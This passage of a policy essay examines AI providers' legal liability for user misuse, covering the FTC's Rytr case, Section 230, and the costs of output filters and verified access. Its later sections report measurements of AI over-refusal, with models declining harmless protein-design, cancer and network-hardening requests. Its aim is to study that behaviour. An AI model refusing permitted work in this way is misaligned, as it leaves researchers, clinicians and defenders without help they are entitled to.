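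Justice William Brennan thought comparing booksellers with food sellers showed why the ordinance was invalid. The Constitution lets a state make food sellers extremely cautious, but equally cautious booksellers would keep lawful books from the public. Brennan called this a form of censorship, "hardly less virulent for being privately administered".

California also warned that booksellers would falsely deny knowing what they sold. Brennan replied that prosecutors could prove knowledge from the circumstances, without an eyewitness who saw the bookseller read the book. He left open what state of mind the Constitution requires, and whether a state may sometimes make a bookseller investigate further. Justice Hugo Black agreed with the result but thought the ruling would change little, because legislatures could keep their old censorship laws by adding a few words about knowledge.

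*Smith* concerned a jail sentence and HF 1606 provides for damages and civil penalties, but that difference probably matters little. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court drew on *Smith* when it limited damages for defaming public officials, and observed that damages can inhibit speakers more than prosecution does. Ten years later it allowed states to hold publishers liable for negligently defaming private individuals, but not for defaming them without fault. Negligence may therefore be enough to justify liability for some harms, but strict liability for speech remains suspect.

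In *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, the law professor Jeff Kosseff (2026) treats HF 1606 as a strict-liability law. He suggests that the Eighth Circuit's review of it may settle what state of mind an AI company must have to be held liable. The reasoning in *Smith* would count heavily against such a law.

The obvious objection to comparing an AI provider to a bookseller is that the provider helps produce the content. It trains the model, decides what the model should refuse and often generates each picture on its own servers. A court in Munich accepted a version of this argument in a case about Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. Techdirt reports that the summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content and temporarily barred Google from spreading the claims.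 However, the publishers had already sent Google a formal demand to stop, so Google knew about the problem.

Making the material does not by itself remove the protection in *Smith*. Newspapers write their own articles, and American law still requires some fault before they must pay for defamation. The reply is stronger about what the provider can check. Brennan relied on the limited number of books that one bookseller could read, but software can inspect each picture in a fraction of a second. It can usually detect a bare breast, but it can't tell whether the woman agreed to the picture. A court could therefore reasonably uphold a duty to run good checks for nudity but reject a penalty for every mistake about facts the provider can't see.

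### The Rytr case

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried holding an AI provider responsible for what its customers might do, then reversed itself. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with 43 templates for emails, blog posts, story plots and other texts. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, one template, added in April 2021, generated testimonials and reviews. The user chose a tone, typed a few words and received up to three drafts. When one user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo", the tool returned a review written as if by a delighted dog owner whose pet was shedding less and had a shinier coat.

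Subscribers who paid $29 a month could generate unlimited reviews. Twenty-four of them generated more than 10,000 each. One generated over 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in a single month, and another generated over 83,000 for packing and moving services.

Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. Rytr had not itself told shoppers anything false, so the FTC relied on a theory called "means and instrumentalities", under which a company is liable if it gives others the means to deceive consumers. The theory goes back to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a manufacturer that labelled clothes as wool when they were not. The shops knew the truth, but the Court still held the manufacturer responsible for the deception of their customers. The FTC also charged Rytr with an unfair practice, meaning one likely to cause substantial injury that consumers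 can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits. In support, it alleged that the review feature had "no or de minimis" legitimate use.

Rytr settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of 16 December 2024 banned the company from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews or advertised for that purpose, normally for 20 years, but it did not require Rytr's other templates to refuse a request for a review. Consumer groups asked in their comments for filters against bulk requests, and the FTC (2024) replied that the existing ban was broad enough. It also told industry critics that it had not concluded that every company offering a review generator was breaking the law.

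Two of the five commissioners dissented. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that the theory had traditionally covered inherently deceptive goods and misleading marketing material. If a product also had lawful uses, the supplier was liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the customer would break the law. A clockmaker once lost on that basis because it had licensed its famous name to a firm it knew was deceiving buyers. Without a knowledge requirement, Ferguson wrote, the theory would also condemn the makers of pencils and word processors. He also objected on free-speech grounds, because the tool helped people write.

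In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024), Holyoak stressed that the FTC had not identified a single Rytr draft that anyone had posted. She also thought the ban went too far even if Rytr had broken the law, because the feature had both useful and harmful applications.

Ferguson later became chairman. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told the FTC to review past orders and, where appropriate, change or set aside any that unduly burdened AI innovation. On 22 December 2025, Ferguson and Mark Meador, by then the only other commissioner, set aside the Rytr order with Rytr's consent. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes this as the agency's first action under the plan.

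The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* largely adopts the dissenters' reasoning. It lists three situations in which the means-and-instrumentalities theory may apply and finds that the complaint fitted none of them:

- The company supplies deceptive marketing material. Rytr had supplied a tool, and the complaint did not allege that customers had used any false reviews.
- The product is inherently deceptive. Rytr's could produce a first draft that an honest customer then corrected.
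- The company knows or has reason to know that a customer will break the law. The complaint described heavy use but did not allege that Rytr knew what customers did with the drafts.

The unfairness charge failed as well, because the complaint did not show a likely injury or prove that the harm outweighed the benefits.

The FTC has reopened an order on its own initiative only a handful of times in 25 years, nearly always to modify it rather than set it aside, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*. On the day it set aside the Rytr order, the agency also sent warning letters to ten companies about its rule on consumer reviews. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement with AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* interprets the two steps as a move away from pursuing the technology and towards pursuing those who publish fake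 reviews. No court has ruled on either approach, so a future commission could go back to pursuing the technology.

### Did the review tool have a real lawful use?

The two sides were closer on the law than the reversal suggests. Ferguson wrote that he might have supported the complaint if the feature really had no legitimate use. They mainly disagreed about whether it had any, which nobody had measured.

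The dissenters thought the lawful use was obvious, because many people find reviews hard to write. Holyoak argued that even an inaccurate draft could help. For example, a customer who reads that the shampoo reduced shedding may remember that her dog now sheds more and correct the draft. She also asked why Rytr would offer three versions if it expected users to post them without checking them.

Truth in Advertising (2024), a consumer group, replied that ordinary customers have no financial reason to buy a tool for writing honest reviews, and that Rytr's marketing appeared to target companies and marketers. The tool also did not require users to describe any experience with the product. Consumer Reports (2024) likewise considered misleading and fraudulent reviews by far the tool's most likely use.

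Rytr's records support the consumer groups if we count reviews. The 24 heaviest users alone generated at least 240,000, an average of at least 10,000 each, which is more than anyone could honestly write. Counting users could give a different answer. Rytr's website claimed over 8 million users. If one in a hundred had used the tool for a single honest review, there would be 80,000 lawful users, compared with the 630 subscribers who generated more than 100 reviews each. The complaint doesn't say how many people generated only a few. The FTC therefore had good evidence of heavy misuse, but not for its claim that lawful use was negligible.

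Judging by the same records, a milder remedy would have been a cap of 20 reviews a month for each account. This would have stopped the bulk users and hardly affected honest customers. The FTC might also have built a case on what Rytr knew. One subscriber signed up with a business email address and generated thousands of reviews for a business of the same name. If Rytr's staff had seen that account and left it open, the company would have struggled to argue that it had no reason to suspect anything.

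### Helping, knowing and taking part

Ferguson borrowed his knowledge requirement partly from the law on aiding and abetting. Since 2023, the Supreme Court has made both that law and a similar copyright doctrine harder to use against companies that serve the general public.

In 2017 an Islamic State gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. A victim's relatives sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for letting the group recruit and raise money on their platforms. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). The companies knew in general that the group used their services, but they treated it much like any other user and had no special link to the attack. Aiding and abetting requires conscious, culpable participation in the wrong, and failing to remove wrongdoers is rarely enough.

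Mexico lost a similar case against American gunmakers. It alleged that the companies knew some dealers sold guns to traffickers but kept supplying those dealers through wholesalers. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Justice Elena Kagan wrote for a unanimous Court that this amounted to indifference at most. Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the manufacturers had helped bring about.

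The third case concerned Cox, an internet provider whose customers pirated music. According to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*, Cox received at least 163,148 infringement notices in two years and cut off 32 subscribers for infringement. A jury awarded Sony and other music companies $1 billion. All nine Supreme Court justices ruled for Cox on 25 March 2026. Justice Clarence Thomas's majority opinion held that a provider is liable for its customers' infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way. A claimant can prove intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it. Knowing about the infringement and failing to cut customers off is not enough.

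Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but would have kept other routes to liability open. The American Bazaar quotes her warning that the ruling "upends the statutory incentive structure that Congress created". Congress had offered internet providers a safe harbour if they adopted a policy of terminating repeat infringers, and a provider that faces no liability has little reason to earn that protection.

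The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* predicts that *Cox* will also make it harder to hold AI companies liable for users' copyright infringement. Together, the three cases suggest that the maker of a voice tool does not aid fraud merely because it knows that some customers are fraudsters. The seller of an app designed only to undress people would be much more likely to be held liable. Rytr's review template falls between the two, and a test like the one in *Cox* would again raise the question of whether the template had a real lawful use.

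These rulings leave room for provider liability. They interpret existing statutes and general legal doctrines rather than the Constitution, so a legislature can write a stricter rule, as Minnesota did. They also concern companies accused of helping someone else commit a wrong, so a claimant can argue instead that the AI company was itself careless or sold a defective product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, the judge let such claims proceed. Claimants in misuse cases now have a strong reason to copy that approach.

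### Does Section 230 cover generated output?

Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online services from liability for their users' posts, could block some of these claims. It prevents courts from treating a service as the publisher of information that comes from "another information content provider". The law defines that term to include anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. It may therefore not protect an AI company whose model wrote a defamatory statement, though it protects a social network that only hosts a user's defamatory post.

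Lawyers for the family suing OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting rely on that definition, according to Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*. They say OpenAI is responsible for creating and developing the information its chatbot uses in its answers. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, remarking that AI can generate content that goes beyond selecting or organising what others have written.

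A provider's best argument is that the user decides what the model generates. This is convincing when someone pastes in a libellous letter and asks for the spelling to be corrected, because the libel was already there, but not when someone asks a neutral question and the model's answer includes a made-up crime. Most misuse lies between these examples. A fraudster, for instance, asks for a letter from "your bank", and the model generates the wording that makes it convincing. Under the statute's text, the provider is probably responsible "in part" for that letter, though no appellate court appears to have decided the question by early December 2026.

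A company that claims its model's output as its own expression to gain First Amendment protection also weakens its Section 230 defense, which requires that the information came from someone else. The Third Circuit reasoned this way in its 2024 TikTok ruling and denied the company Section 230 protection for its recommendations. Even where Section 230 applies, it does not block federal criminal prosecutions or intellectual-property claims.

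### Texas and Congress

Texas chose the intent standard in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026. The act forbids developing or deploying an AI system in a way that intentionally aims to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. It also forbids developing or distributing a system with the "sole intent" of producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes. Under the act, a company is not liable merely because someone else used its system in a forbidden way. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and a company has 60 days to correct a violation before the state can sue. Penalties reach $200,000 for a violation that a company can't correct.

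This act gives a provider like xAI little reason to refuse lawful requests, since nobody could plausibly say that it built Grok solely to make illegal images. But the act does little about the fake nudes that a general-purpose tool makes when its filters are poor. Even the seller of a dedicated nudification app might escape liability by adding a harmless feature and calling it a second purpose. A ban on systems designed or marketed mainly for abuse would cover such an app without exposing the makers of general-purpose tools to strict liability.

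As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed a law on AI providers' liability for misuse. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal claim for the harm they cause, as JD Supra's *Emerging Legal Challenges* explains. An earlier bill by Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal would have removed Section 230 protection from generative AI. It stalled in the Senate in December 2023, when Senator Ted Cruz objected to passing it without a vote, and lapsed at the end of that Congress. The AI LEAD Act will also lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, the day Durbin leaves the Senate.

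## The cost of restricting what models generate

If a state bans an output or makes providers liable for it, providers have to find a way to stop their models from generating it. The available methods rely mainly on the wording of a request, so they also stop people who mean no harm. How many they stop depends heavily on how broad the restriction is. One recent filter against weapons information blocks about one request in 2,000, while some models refuse most of the harmless requests in a test of protein design.

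### How providers restrict outputs

A provider can start by filtering the training data. Anderljung and Hazell report that OpenAI removed violent and sexual images from the data for its image generator DALL-E 2, because a model trained on few such images is worse at making them. The provider can inspect the material it removes, but at this stage it has no users to observe, so filtering makes the model less capable for everybody.

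Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests by showing them examples of such requests with suitable refusals. The model learns to refuse similar requests, which can lead to over-refusal, where it refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a user asking how to kill a Python process, which only means stopping a computer program. The model can consider the whole conversation, including what users say about themselves, but it can't check whether those claims are true.

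Classifiers are separate filters that score how likely an exchange is to be harmful, based on the prompt, the output or both. The provider sets the score at which an exchange is blocked, and a stricter setting blocks more misuse but also more lawful requests. A prompt classifier can act before the model answers, but it has to predict harm without the answer. An output classifier may misjudge an answer because it lacks the question. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has therefore tried a classifier that assesses each answer alongside its question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the company had people attack both designs, the new one had less than half as many serious failures per attempt.

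Finally, a provider can reserve a capability for users whose identity or employer it has checked, so it knows something about who is asking as well as what they ask.

None of these methods can show what a user will later do with the output. A series of requests reveals more than a single one, and Anderljung and Hazell suggest investigating users who repeatedly generate suspicious material. But the provider must still infer the user's purpose from text, which can mislead. In 2023, DALL-E 2 rejected a prompt for Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. Anderljung and Hazell also warn that a crude filter for sexual images might block any prompt that mentions the breaststroke.

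### The arithmetic of rare misuse

Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests a day, and one in 10,000 is malicious. That makes 1,000 malicious requests and 9,999,000 lawful ones. The table compares two filters that both catch 95% of the malicious requests but wrongly flag different numbers of lawful ones.

| | Filter that wrongly blocks 0.5% | Filter that wrongly blocks 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
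| Malicious requests stopped | 950 | 950 |
| Lawful requests refused | About 50,000 | About 5,000 |
| Lawful requests refused for each malicious one stopped | 53 | 5 |
| Share of refusals that are correct | 2% | 16% |

The 0.5% filter correctly allows 99.5% of lawful requests, yet 98% of the requests it blocks are lawful, because lawful requests far outnumber malicious ones. Catching every malicious request would hardly improve the ratio, since the filter would still block 50 lawful requests for each malicious one. The ratio would improve much only if the filter wrongly blocked a smaller share of lawful requests.

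A provider can lower that rate by improving its classifier or by restricting less. Suppose 5% of all requests concern computer security, and a filter against hacking wrongly blocks a tenth of those. It then blocks 0.5% of lawful requests overall. If only 0.5% of requests concern toxic chemicals, a filter against chemical weapons with the same error rate on its subject blocks just 0.05%. A rule against anything misleading might apply to half of all requests, and a filter with that error rate would refuse about 500,000 lawful requests a day.

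Whether a filter is worthwhile depends on how much harm malicious requests would do. If a lawful request is worth $1 to the user, the 0.5% filter breaks even when a malicious request would do $53 of harm on average, and the 0.05% filter breaks even at about $5. Both break-even figures double if half of the blocked malicious users get the same output elsewhere.

Requests for help with chemical weapons are probably much rarer than one in 10,000. At one in a million, even the 0.05% filter would refuse over 500 lawful requests for each malicious one, so each malicious request it refused would have to prevent over $500 of harm for the filter to break even. That is still very little compared with the damage from a poisoning, even if hardly anyone who asks could carry one out. A misleading advertisement often does less than $53 of harm, and a filter against misleading text would make far more mistakes.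 Narrow filters against rare, severe harms can therefore cost little compared with the harm they prevent, but broad filters usually don't.

### What deployed filters cost

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test of the first version of the company's filters on 5,000 real conversations. The filters, which narrowly target information about weapons of mass destruction, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

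Cunningham and colleagues reduced the computing needed for filtering by checking exchanges in two stages. The first stage is a simple calculation on numbers the model produces internally while it writes an answer, so it adds almost no computation. It passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a more computationally intensive classifier, and the system uses the combined score to decide whether to block them. In a trial on live traffic in December 2025, the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. It needed 3.5% as much computing as the older filters, which would probably add less than 1% to the computing needed to run the model.

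The 0.05% includes correct refusals, so the rate of mistaken refusals is lower. Most of the fall from 0.38% must have come from something other than the new design, such as different settings, because the same paper's version of the older design refused just 0.073% of live traffic.

People can still evade filters. Testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking the new system and found one serious weakness. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that one evasion technique prompted the US government to impose export controls on Anthropic's newest models. The company added a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

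Filters on broader subjects interfere with more use. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and building advanced AI, according to *Behold Mythos!*. Flagged requests normally went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the company tuned these safeguards conservatively and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions. The gap between that figure and 0.05% of queries is very wide, although the two aren't directly comparable because a session can contain many requests.

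The next version made it possible to measure how much the safeguards reduce performance. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, are the same model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and is available only to vetted users. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software developer paddo (2026) compares their scores on 66 technical tasks, such as physics simulations and formal proofs. Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%, although none of the tasks involved hacking. Anthropic attributed the gap to tasks on which an earlier, less precise version of its cyber safeguards had intervened. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger than five points.

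Anthropic reports that the safeguards it released with Fable 5.1 make 60% fewer mistakes about cybersecurity and react 85% less often to harmless biology questions. In the system card, its report on the model's safety tests, Anthropic says it still expects the safeguards to block some harmless uses out of caution.

Passing a request to a weaker fallback model inconveniences the user less than refusing it, but it can create a new risk. paddo notes that in one of Anthropic's security tests, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 involved a response from the fallback model. The filter had sent the most suspicious requests to the model that was easier to attack.

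The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defends the filters even though they are imprecise. He argues that the public was never going to get an unfiltered Fable, so the realistic alternative was to use Opus for every query instead of 5% of them. This is a good reply to complaints about a newly released model, but a weaker defence of a law that imposes filters on a model people already use without them.

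### The users who bear the cost

For most people, over-refusal is now a small problem. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google through several test sets in August 2026. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and between 15.2% and 45.2% of the harder FalseReject. FalseReject consists of prompts likely to trigger mistaken refusals, so the second range doesn't estimate how often models refuse in everyday use. But it suggests that people whose ordinary work sounds dangerous will be refused much more often than everyone else.

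Biologists are among the people these restrictions affect. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 on 47 protein-design tasks. Each task had three versions, which asked the same kind of question about different target proteins. In one task, the harmless version asks for a molecule that binds to EGFR, a human protein that several cancer drugs target, and the riskiest asks for one that binds to a bacterial toxin. The table shows how often six of the models refused.

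| Model | Harmless version | Riskiest version |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% |

Kimi K2.6 refused almost everything regardless of the target, while Grok 4.20 distinguished between targets much better. A stricter filter can block more harmless requests without adding any protection. Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many harmless requests as Opus 4.6 but caught nothing extra, because Opus 4.6 already refused all of the riskiest ones.

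Even a refusal in the right-hand column isn't always correct, because those prompts also describe legitimate research. A molecule that binds to a toxin, for example, could be the start of an antidote. On 15 further prompts with an openly harmful aim, all of the models in the table refused at least 96% of the time. Three models not in the table, including Mistral Large 3, refused about 1% of the time, so a low refusal rate can mean either good judgement or no safeguards.

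These refusals also matter more than refusals in a chat, because one refusal can stop an entire automated design process that a model is running.

Computer security has a similar problem, because defenders have to discuss attacks. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 requests from an American student competition in which teams defend live networks against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them, a figure that includes answers too vague to be useful. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (making a system harder to break into) and none of those about reading activity logs.

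The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were defenders or had permission, compared with 11.6% of other requests. Students may have been more likely to explain themselves when a request sounded alarming. But when Campbell and colleagues removed the explanations, the refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7%, so the explanations themselves seem to have caused many of the refusals. A plausible reason is that attackers make the same claims.

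The models in this study date from 2024, so the percentages probably don't describe current ones, but a model still can't check a claim that someone types into a prompt. Campbell and colleagues add that attackers can choose a model without safeguards, while defenders often have to use the one their employer approves. A filter could therefore slow defenders down more than attackers.

There is much less evidence on clinicians. Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a reporter who asked Fable 5 about types of cancer and how misinformation about cancer spreads, and the model handed over to Opus 4.8. One reporter's test can't show how often this happens to doctors, and nobody appears to have measured it. The stakes could be high, since a doctor treating a poisoned patient may need to ask the same questions as a poisoner.

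### Verified access and its privacy cost

If a provider can't tell a defender from an attacker by the text of a request, it can look for evidence elsewhere. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic invites organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic has a separate verification programme for each field.

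Exempting verified users from a filter can prevent many mistakes, because the people it wrongly blocks tend to work in a few professions. Suppose verified users send 30,000 of the 50,000 lawful requests that the 0.5% filter refuses each day. Exempting them would cut lawful refusals from 53 to 21 for each malicious request stopped, as long as no misuser passed the check.

Some people with access to the less restricted model will misuse it, however. Verification establishes who people are but not what they will do, so a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen password would still get access. Anthropic's code scanner, Claude Security, limits this risk. According to paddo, it shows business customers the flaws that Mythos finds but does not let them write the prompts.

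Verification also favours people with a recognised employer. An independent researcher who looks for software flaws at home may do the same work as a bank's security team but have nothing to show an examiner. According to paddo, in September the life-sciences programme accepted only organisations in the United States.

Applicants also lose privacy because they have to reveal who they are and usually something about their work. The provider can then connect a named person or organisation with every sensitive question they ask. A drug company may not want another firm to know which proteins it is studying. Ordinary users can lose privacy too, since thezvi says that Fable 5 came with a requirement to retain data for 30 days. Those records help a provider spot misuse, but thieves could steal them or courts could demand them. There don't seem to be any measurements of how many people avoid lawful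 questions for this reason.

A company is free to make people register before asking about a subject. A law requiring this would be harder to defend in the United States, because the Supreme Court rejected a similar requirement for receiving foreign propaganda in *Lamont v. Postmaster General*. The Court upheld age checks for pornographic websites in 2025, but those exist to protect children, so a registration rule for biology questions would need a different justification.

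### Open-weight models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't enforce its filters on copies that others run, verify the people who download the model, or see what they ask it. Refusal training stays in the weights, but users can train it away. Other companies that host the model can choose whether to add their own filter. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, tested an open-weight model both with the developer's filter and on another host without one.

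The developer of an open-weight model can best prevent misuse before release, when it still controls every copy. A law could require it to remove certain training data or test for dangerous abilities at that stage. Penalizing the developer for each unlawful output would make much less sense, because it can't monitor or recall copies after release.

Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, shows how little protection such a model may have. In tests by American and British government evaluators, published by the US standards agency NIST, K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting cyberattacks. The most capable American models got further in a simulated attack on a company network, completing an average of 28.5 of 32 steps, compared with 17 for K3. But according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the evaluators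 had turned off those models' safeguards, which remain on in the public versions.

Moonshot left cyberattack material out of the training for Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026, so that the model would not extend what freely available models can do. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that a version trained with this material solved 90.5% of the tasks in Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, while the released version solved 81%.

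On this test, the cuts achieved what Moonshot wanted. Without them, K3.1 Pro would have overtaken V4.1-Flash, an open-weight rival from DeepSeek that scored 85.7%, but the released version does not. K3.1 Pro is still far better at hacking than its predecessor, K3, which scored 33.3%. The uncut version would have scored 57 points higher than K3, and the cuts removed only about a sixth of that gain.

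The effect was probably small for two reasons. Finding flaws in software depends largely on understanding software, and Moonshot was trying to improve that understanding. K3.1 Pro is also a further-trained version of K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, so leaving material out of the new training would not have erased what K3 had already learned.

The benefit is smaller still if attackers can download V4.1-Flash instead. The cuts also make K3.1 Pro less useful to people who test their own systems for flaws. Anthropic can give such users Mythos, but Moonshot could restore the missing ability only by training it back in or sharing the uncut version. Anyone who received those weights could pass them on.

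## The cost of finding and punishing users

Unlike a filter, a conduct rule puts little burden on people who have done nothing wrong, but somebody has to find the offender, prove what he did and punish him. Victims and the state bear most of that effort and expense. A case can fail at any of several steps, so even a well-drafted law may lead to very few convictions.

### From a report to a conviction

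Suppose callers using imitated voices take $2,000 from each of 300 grandparents. The numbers in the table are invented, but a real case has to pass every step.

| Step | Cases left out of 300 | Who mainly pays |
|---|---|---|
| The victim reports the fraud | 60 | The victim, in time and embarrassment |
| The police investigate | 30 | The police |
| They identify the caller and collect evidence | 6 | The police, and companies that search their records |
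| They arrest him | 2 | Police and prosecutors, often in two countries |
| A court convicts him | 1 | Prosecutors and courts, and taxpayers if he goes to prison |

The caller is hard to identify because the number on the victim's phone may be false, and the bank account may belong to someone the caller paid to open it. The company behind the voice tool may have a record of the clip, but the police have to know which company to ask. Kolina Koltai of the investigative group Bellingcat says in Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* that the company is extremely hard to identify without the suspect's device or browser history.

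If the caller lives abroad, American police need a foreign government's help to arrest him, and few governments would go through an extradition over $2,000. They might do it for someone who had defrauded hundreds of people, but linking him to all those cases takes more work.

Encouraging victims to come forward helps only if the police can investigate the extra reports. If all 300 victims reported the fraud and the police could still investigate only 30 cases, there would still be about one conviction. If cheap AI tools let the callers defraud 600 people and police capacity stays the same, the chance of conviction falls to one in 600, even though no caller has become better at hiding.

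### What it would take to deter the caller

The standard economic theory of deterrence comes from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968. Becker assumes that people commit a crime when they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time on something else. For an offender who cares only about average gains and losses, the deterrent is

expected penalty = chance of punishment × size of the penalty

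If the caller gains $2,000 from each fraud and is convicted once for every 300, a $100,000 fine costs him an average of $333 per fraud, leaving him with $1,667. To cancel the gain, the penalty would have to be equivalent to losing $600,000. If he would pay $50,000 to avoid a year in prison, that is a twelve-year sentence for a $2,000 fraud.

The result is less absurd for a professional. Someone who commits 300 such frauds takes $600,000 and has roughly a 63% chance of at least one conviction. If the police can then prove the other 299 frauds, a court can send him to prison and order him to repay everything. But the police often can't prove them, and he may have spent the money.

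In Becker's model, society's loss from crime is the harm done plus the expense of catching, convicting and punishing offenders. Convicting a tenth as many callers and fining each ten times as much would deter a purely calculating offender equally well and save money on policing. Becker thought this might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries caught few criminals and punished them harshly.

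That policy has several problems. Most offenders can't pay huge fines, prison is expensive, and juries may refuse to convict when the sentence seems out of proportion. Offenders also seem to respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the penalty. In Becker's model, this means they like risk and would rather face a small chance of a severe punishment than a larger chance of a mild one.

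Later research supports putting more weight on the chance of getting caught. Nagin (2013), in *Deterrence*, reviewed studies of police presence and found consistent evidence that it deters crime, while lengthening already long prison sentences had at most a modest effect. The National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, summarised his findings in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". In another essay titled *Deterrence*, Nagin specifies that the certainty of apprehension matters more than the severity of what follows. This suggests that raising arrests from 2 in 300 to 20 in 300 would deter the callers more than a twelve-year sentence would.

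Hiring more detectives may still do little to deter phone fraudsters who don't notice the change. *Arrested Development*, an article on deterrence, reports that none of the earlier studies it cites found any link between the actual risk of punishment and the risk people perceive. A burglar can see a police patrol, but a fraudster in another country has no obvious way of knowing that police in Ohio have hired more detectives.

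Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares making people pay for harm afterwards with setting safety rules beforehand. He wrote about accidents, but the four factors he identified also apply to misuse:

- Liability works better when the people taking a risk understand it better than a regulator does.
- It works badly when they can't pay for the harm they cause, because they have less to lose.
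- It also works badly when they are unlikely to face a lawsuit.
- It can cost less to administer, because courts act only after harm occurs, while a regulator has to supervise everyone.

The caller may have no money and is unlikely to be sued, so the threat of liability gives him little reason to stop. A large provider has money and is easy to find, which helps explain why victims and legislatures turn to it instead. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that combining liability with regulation is generally better than relying on either alone, because regulators know too little about the risks and some of those liable escape suit or can't pay.

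### One arrest for every 302 reports

xAI's figures on Grok allow a rough comparison with the invented ones. In July 2026 the company sued Terry Harwood, a user whom police had arrested on charges of sexually exploiting minors. Its complaint, according to the Riverfront Times, gives more exact versions of the figures it used against Minnesota: 52,222 suspended accounts and 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for such reports. With at least 244 arrests, that is one for every 302 reports.

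This doesn't mean that 301 out of 302 offenders escaped. Arrests lag behind reports, so some arrests are still to come, and others may have followed reports from 2025. One person can also be the subject of several reports; xAI says that Harwood opened multiple accounts under false identities.

Many users are also outside the reach of American police. Across all companies, NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* traces 77% of reports to users outside the United States and 9% to users inside it, with the rest of unknown origin. If xAI's reports followed that pattern, about 6,600 of them would concern users in the United States. If all 244 arrests were also made there, that would be one arrest for every 27 of those reports.

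In other ways the ratio may be too favourable, because some of the people arrested will never be convicted and the count leaves out offences that xAI missed or didn't report. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) describes a claim that a Wyoming man used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images and videos from one photograph of his stepdaughter as a child. According to the lawsuit, xAI sent NCMEC a single tip about her.

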